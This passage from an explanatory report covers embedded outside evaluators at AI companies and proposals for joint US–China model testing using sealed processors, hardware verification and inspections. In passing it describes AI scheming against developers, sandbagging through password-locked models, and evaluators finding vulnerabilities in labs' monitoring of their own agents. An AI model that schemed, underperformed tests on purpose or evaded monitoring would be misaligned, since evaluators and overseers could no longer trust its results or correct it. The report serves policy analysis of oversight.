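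Anthropic also sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, with only METR in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Yet according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says an outside evaluator must have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's review does not yet meet the last of these requirements, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

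### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September, between the pledges and the contracts, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and makes no payment that depends on their findings.
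2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and findings. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons.
4. The company does not retaliate, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will survive an unflattering report.
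5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

Many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these conditions. But readers who want reliable reports would ask for most of them too, and the conditions are specific enough to compare with actual contracts.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting the Forum's conditions, but it denies METR access to the model's architecture, a restriction the fifth condition would not allow. Anthropic's plans with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, do worse on the first condition. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work, and Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A harsh report could therefore put at risk both Faculty's contract and Accenture's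 joint business with Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreements meet the second condition fairly well, because OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities. They fall short of the fifth, because OpenAI selects the staff and much of the material. The chief executive of Transluce signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted access that OpenAI has to approve in advance. An evaluator that insists on every condition may get no access, so the minimum conditions are in practice a starting point for negotiation.

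Under its own rules, Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the team evaluating it, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. It argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It wants outsiders to also see versions saved during training, the tasks and rewards the company used, and how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers much of this, including saved versions and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, but OpenAI chooses which versions to share.

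The US government has asked for much less. An accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that clause by giving one sympathetic auditor brief access. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that the accord is voluntary and that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators or what access they would get.

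### Did the companies deliver what they promised?

Critics argue that OpenAI has not given outside evaluators the employee-level access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he thinks it picked good partners. But he points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. With employee-level access, evaluators could ordinarily talk to staff without management choosing which ones.

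According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays a report by the American broadcaster NPR, assessors can hold substantive conversations only with OpenAI staff on an approved list and have to involve management before talking to anyone else. They cannot read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that unrestricted interviews are how evaluators discover what they have missed. OpenAI replies that no industry standard exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

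Some of the critics have grievances against OpenAI. The publisher of Mother Jones is suing it over copyright, and OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the programme treats auditors as hired contractors. But the main facts do not depend on these critics, because Apollo acknowledged in its own announcement that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo meets, and OpenAI itself disclosed the smaller scope of METR's work.

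OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, an evaluator could be allowed to interview everyone and still learn little. The fourth condition in the Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation but does not protect the employees who talk to them.

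The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could carry their secrets to a competitor. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Secrets could also leak if an evaluator is hacked. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

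The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. How a company rewards a model during training, for example, may be valuable to a competitor and may also explain why the model cheats. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' sources say that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

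Barring people from working at two companies at once would protect secrets but leave fewer people able to compare the companies. A customer or government choosing between Claude and GPT would learn more from someone who had examined both with the same methods than from two teams that had each examined one.

### Has a report on a competitor changed anyone's decision?

There seems to be no public example of an AI company changing a decision because of an evaluator's report on a competitor. The changes on record were responses to evaluations of the company's own work. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise part of it. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators, but he was responding to the pledge rather than to a test result. Companies may have privately made changes in response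 to reports on competitors, since admitting to the same problem would be embarrassing.

The terms of publication make such changes less likely. A weakness that evaluators find in OpenAI's monitoring may well exist in Anthropic's too, but OpenAI received the 61 pages and Anthropic could read only the summary. OpenAI has good reason not to publish instructions for evading its safeguards, yet a competitor would need those details to check its own system.

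METR has found a partial way around this. One of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR announced these findings in March 2026 and did similar work at OpenAI four months later. An evaluator can take its general experience from one company to the next without taking anyone's secrets. Each company gets a report on its own system, so neither has to accept a report about the other.

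## Proposals for shared AI evaluation between states

METR can work at Anthropic one month and at OpenAI a few months later because both companies let it in. No evaluator moves between American and Chinese companies like this. Researchers have proposed bodies that would test models from both countries under rules agreed by both governments. Nobody seems to have set one up, and so far the two governments have only agreed to talk.

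The case for such a body depends on five premises:

1. The American and Chinese governments both want to know what the other country's models can do.
2. Tests can tell them.
3. The tests can run without giving away the models or the test questions.
4. Each side can check the machinery for itself.
5. The results would affect what somebody decides.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The actual chance may be higher, because governments that badly wanted the information would pay engineers to build better machinery. But better computer security would help with only two of the five premises.

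### Do both governments want the information?

The US and Chinese governments already put effort into learning about each other's AI models. CAISI tests Chinese models, and laboratories in Beijing test Claude and GPT. After meeting the Chinese vice premier in New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Boston 25 News, *Bessent*, 2026).

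One country's caution isn't enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American research institute RAND, considers a badly secured model that makes it easier for terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction. A country that held back alone could fall behind while doing little to reduce the danger, so it needs to know what its rival is doing.

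But a government that wants its rival's information may still refuse to trade for it if the rival would gain more. The United States can already download many of the best Chinese models and test them without permission, while China can't do the same with Claude or GPT. China would therefore learn more from a shared body than the United States would, unless the body also tested the models that Chinese companies keep private and those that the Chinese army uses.

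Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued for keeping advanced chips from China because computing power is one of America's clearest advantages. Anyone who agrees with him will probably expect a shared laboratory to reduce that advantage. Bessent said on 20 November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

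The imbalance will last only as long as Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. If they stop, the US government will have to negotiate for the access it now gets by downloading them.

### Successes are easier to accept than failures

Kimi K3 once completed an entire simulated attack, which shows that it can do so even if people object to the testers' prompts. If a shared body reported only what models had managed to do, both governments could confirm its findings by repeating the run.

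Failures are harder to interpret, because models can recognise tests and weak harnesses can hide abilities. Rivals also worry that the tested party may have trained its model to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is fairly easy to do. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built "password-locked" models, which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could often recover the hidden ability by training the model on a few good answers.

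That is encouraging, but it means a tester must be allowed to train the model as well as question it, which a company will be much more reluctant to permit. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges in model evaluation, alongside aggregate models, where a dangerous ability may come from several models working together.

Baker and colleagues argue that even if two governments can verify that a model scored below some limit, they still need a separate argument that staying below the limit makes the model safe. A shared body could more confidently warn that a model can do something dangerous than certify that it can't.

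### Testing a model that nobody may see

The usual proposal for protecting both the model and the questions is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Suppose Arden has a secret model and Brume has secret questions. The test would go like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and publishes a certificate that lets anybody check signatures made with that key.
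2. Arden and Brume agree on a testing program. Both read its code and calculate its hash.
3. The processor loads the program into the sealed area, calculates the hash itself and signs it.
4. Arden and Brume check the signature and the hash. If both are right, Arden sends its model and Brume sends its questions, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

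Brume can test Arden's model without receiving it or showing Arden the questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing private data, demonstrated a test of this kind with AISI and Anthropic on Nvidia chips. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions.

Using harmless stand-ins let AISI and Anthropic work openly, as cobalt did for Britain and Norway, and the software evidently works. But AISI and Anthropic had no reason to attack each other's machines, and GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

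#### How much can a score give away?

A score between 0 and 100%, with two decimal places, can take 10,001 values, which is about 13 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. If Brume wrote a dishonest test that smuggled the model out through its scores, the test would have to run about 600 billion times. A limit on the number of test runs would be enough to prevent this.

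Some secrets are much smaller than a model, though. If Brume asks whether Arden's model can break into a particular radio system, the one-bit answer may be exactly what Brume's spies want to know, so Arden might reasonably refuse the question however good the processor is.

A sealed area also suits fixed questions better than the open-ended work that finds the worst problems. In that work, skilled testers read a model's answers, notice something odd and try again. They learn a lot about the model by reading its answers, but if they can see only a score, they may miss a fault or an error in the test, such as the misnamed file that spoiled several attempts in the allied institutes' hacking tests.

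#### The person holding the machine

These processors protect secrets mainly against other software and are much weaker against somebody who can open the case. The October 2025 paper "TEE.fail" describes an attack using a device, made from parts costing less than $1,000, that sits between a processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, which let them make a fake sealed area look genuine. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to resist.

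Cloud computing companies can largely manage the risk of physical attacks on their machines by locking their buildings, but in a test between rival states, the building's owner is one of the likely attackers. A state that hosts the test of its own model could forge a good score, and a rival that hosts it could copy the model.

### Checking the machinery

The signing keys come from the manufacturer, and the makers of the leading AI chips are American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in chips it sold to China. Nvidia denied there were any, but China is unlikely to accept a test result because it was signed with an Nvidia key, just as the United States would be unlikely to accept one signed with a Huawei key.

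Arden and Brume could run the test twice, once on each country's chips, and accept the score only if the two results matched. Faking a result would then require rigging both machines. Either machine could still be rigged to steal the model, though, because both would have held a copy. Cryptographers can split a calculation between two machines so that neither holds the whole model, but current methods are far too slow for routine tests of large models.

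Harack and colleagues would have both countries verify the hardware. Their scheme needs simple verification devices in each country's ordinary data centres, and a mutually verified data centre that can run calculations on private data. A check on one of Arden's models could work as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries agree on the designs for the shared centre. They pick chips at random from each delivery and take them apart. The remaining chips go into a building on neutral ground, under seals from both sides.
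2. In Arden's own data centres, the verification devices record the data passing between the AI chips. For each stretch of work, a device sends Brume a hash of the record, while Arden keeps the record itself. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Arden can't change the record afterwards without changing the hash, and Brume can't read the record from the hash.
3. Once Brume has the hashes, it picks some stretches at random.
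4. Arden sends those records to the shared centre in encrypted form. The centre checks them against the hashes and repeats the work to see whether it gives the result Arden declared.
5. The shared centre runs Brume's secret tests on the model that Arden declared, and releases only the agreed result.

Suppose the devices divide Arden's work into 30,000 stretches and the centre repeats 300 of them, which takes about 1% of the original computing. If Arden has lied about 1% of the stretches, it will escape detection about 5% of the time. If it has lied about 0.1%, it will escape detection 74% of the time. That is a serious weakness, because a short burst of training at the end may be enough to teach a model to fail tests. The parties would do better to check all the late training and sample the rest.

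Repeating the work exactly is also difficult. AI chips round off their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and these small differences can grow over a long calculation. The shared centre therefore has to allow some difference between results, which a cheat could exploit. The engineers at Banbury had similar trouble with Huawei's files.

Neither the device nor the data centre would detect a computer that Arden had kept secret. Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden computing with power meters and other sensors at known sites, and with intelligence gathering elsewhere.

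#### Neutral ground and American chips

With a neutral site, neither rival would have the machine in its own building. But the host country could also tamper with the site, so both sides would need guards and cameras there.

American policy is also a practical obstacle. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations could rent. A few days later Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A neutral centre containing American chips that Chinese engineers may dismantle would almost certainly need an exemption from any such rules.

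The shared centre could use Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times reports was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Taking one apart at the centre would teach Chinese engineers little they couldn't learn from one they had bought. The tests would run more slowly than on newer chips, but the centre only has to check samples.

#### Who watches the watchers?

If nobody is allowed to see both the model and the questions, it is hard to tell whether a test was fair. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem with private evaluations. A partial solution is to make the infrastructure transparent, so that anyone could read the testing program and the scoring rules, while Arden's parameters and Brume's questions stayed secret.

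Brume might still slip in a few questions that measured military abilities, or make mistakes. The two sides could deal with this by random selection, as in the warhead inspections. Suppose Brume commits to 1,000 questions, and Arden then picks 100 at random to read and discard. If 50 of the 1,000 break the rules, the chance that Arden sees none of them is below 1%. This would also expose a set with as high an error rate as FrontierMath, provided that Arden's experts could recognise a wrong answer.

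If only one question were meant for spying, the method would miss it 90% of the time. For the most sensitive subjects, the two sides would probably have to write the questions together and accept that testers from both countries would read them.

#### Engineers, inspectors and informers

Researchers disagree about how much a scheme like this has to wait for better hardware. Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate is based on pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres.

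Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- separate sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect determined states to get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people could give some assurance soon. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), agree that many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but argue that more access, such as inspectors inside data centres, can often substitute for technology. That would save years, but inspectors would learn much more than a device would reveal,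 so the host may refuse them.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and the value of having six depends heavily on this. If each layer catches half of all violations, a violator escapes all six only 1.6% of the time. If the three layers that rely on people succeed or fail together, the figure rises to 6.3%. They might well do so, since a project with few staff, all of them loyal, would defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews alike and would leave spies with fewer people to recruit. An engineer in China who reported a violation to a body with American members might also face an espionage charge. (Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.)

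| Part of the scheme | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some versions are already common | Open designs that both sides have vetted, and better protection from physical attack |
| Taps on data between chips | Designs, and perhaps some suitable equipment | A way to show that the chips did only the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Ordinary sensors | Reliable estimates of how much power the declared work should use |
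| Shared data centre | The proposal | Small clusters that both sides have secured |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

This table mostly follows Baker and colleagues' 2025 list. The researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford one. The RAND paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

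Baker and colleagues warn that devices built to monitor chips could also expose secrets or concentrate power, especially if the same devices can switch the chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. China would probably want that requirement in writing before allowing American-designed devices in its data centres.

### When a better tester would change a decision

The worked example on bias gives one way to judge the last premise. In that example, an accusation from a possibly hostile tester left the chance of a violation at 41%, while an agreed finding from a joint body raised it to 82%.

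Suppose Arden would lose 30 by withdrawing a model and 50 by ignoring a real danger. On the expected-loss rule, it should act on any warning that is more than 60% likely to be right (30 divided by 50), so it would ignore the hostile tester's warning and act on the joint body's. A government with a threshold of 5% would act on either warning, and one with a threshold of 90% would act on neither. A shared body changes decisions only for governments whose thresholds fall between the two warnings' probabilities of being right.

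Governments sometimes act quickly against a model. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two Claude models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Washington was therefore willing to see a leading American model withdrawn, at least for a while. But it was acting on its own judgement, and yielding to a finding that Chinese officials had helped to write would have been harder politically.

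The objection is that neither government has promised to do anything when a model fails a test. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models for how much they help people get weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, developers would have to fix the problem, and show with further tests that they had fixed it, before releasing the model widely. Both governments would then know what had to follow a bad result before they saw whose model had failed, instead of each deciding afterwards.

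Shared results might still matter to others, such as a hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil choosing between an American and a Chinese model. These buyers have no reason to care which government the results embarrass, and they would probably give more weight to a finding signed by testers from both countries than to one from CAISI or Beijing alone.

### Who might run the tests

| Form | Who would test | Would members have to accept the results? |
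|---|---|---|
| US–China body | American and Chinese staff together | Only if the founding agreement required it |
| Network of national institutes | Each institute, using shared methods | No, unless they added mutual recognition |
| "IAEA for AI" | International staff | Perhaps, if a treaty gave the agency that power |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear | Unclear |
| Exchange of methods | Each country separately | No |

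A US–China body would resemble ABACC, with each side's staff taking part in the other's work. This design suits a field in which two countries produce most of the leading models, and findings signed by both sides would be hard to dismiss. But it would have the same problem of blocked findings. It also isn't obvious who would represent China. CAISI is part of the US government and runs tests itself, whereas the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of existing institutions.

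Members of the existing network of national institutes have learned a lot by testing the same models and comparing results. China is not a member, but it could take part in one exercise without joining. For example, CAISI and a laboratory in Beijing could each test the same downloadable model and exchange prompts and scores, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or build a data centre, and they would at least find out how much of the disagreement between their results comes from their methods.

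The leaders of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI. The comparison makes the idea look more workable than it is. The IAEA's compulsory inspections are mainly for countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China chose which of their civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency would have to begin with the two most powerful countries, which the IAEA has never had to do. AI is also harder to track than uranium, because inspectors can't weigh a model's abilities and copying a model leaves the original in place. An agency could count chips more easily because they are physical, as Harack and colleagues point out.

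China has proposed its own global body. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi Jinping used a 2025 summit in South Korea to promote a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials have said it could be based in Shanghai. It may find members fairly easily, since China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). But Dawn's article doesn't mention testing. If the organisation did test models, Washington would distrust its results for much the same reasons that Beijing distrusts CAISI's.

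Exchanging test methods would require the least of each country. They would share methods, as in the OECD's Test Guidelines, but without inspections or a duty to accept foreign data. Each country could improve its own tests and better understand the other's. The risk is that a good method for finding a dangerous ability is also useful for producing one.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) weighs this risk by asking whether working together would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification methods and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation, but that joint work on the tests themselves is less suitable. So the two countries might sensibly build the sealed testing machine together while continuing to write their most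 dangerous questions separately.

Dong, at Tsinghua University, thinks the two countries can begin before they trust each other. The RAND researchers would start with research funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the proposed tools, so that the tools work by the time states want an agreement. In a 2024 article for the Brookings Institution in Washington, Webster and Hass advised the two governments to focus official talks on achievable goals, including an understanding on military uses of AI. Brookings has also held unofficial meetings on AI with Tsinghua since 2019, and the participants have drawn up a shared glossary.

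These positions are compatible. McGuire's concern about American advantages is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, but even he could support joint tests of models that anyone can download, because China already has those models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Expectations for the talks were low. That summer Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

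Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Either government could use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous model, but the announcement did not describe how the recipient could verify the warning.

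Bessent spoke more directly about testing in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before companies release them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as adding that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. He expected to discuss testing methods, and did not suggest that either country would hand over a model or act on the other's findings.

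On 19 November, a few hours before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi had called that summer for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. After the meeting, the Chinese government said the two sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

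The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what these would be or when negotiations would start. The promise doesn't necessarily contradict his speech. The sort of global regulation he rejects would clearly include an "IAEA for AI" or a powerful organisation based in Shanghai, but it might not include an arrangement between two governments.

Bessent also said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. The new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). A week later, Udinmwen (2026)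 pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice.

| Subject | Source | What it says about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Nothing specific |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Warnings only |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Methods, which he expected to discuss |
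| Human involvement in military actions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | No means of checking |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press briefing, 20 November | No details |

The military understanding is the most concrete of these, but it would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more so after five years of work. A military system can require a human to press a button, but a satellite can't show whether that person had time to think. However, they think states can already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, as long as the country that shares it can tolerate the chance of misuse.

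The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and one of them expects to compare testing methods. Neither has publicly agreed to accept the other's test results, to let a joint body test its models, or to delay a release because of that body's findings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
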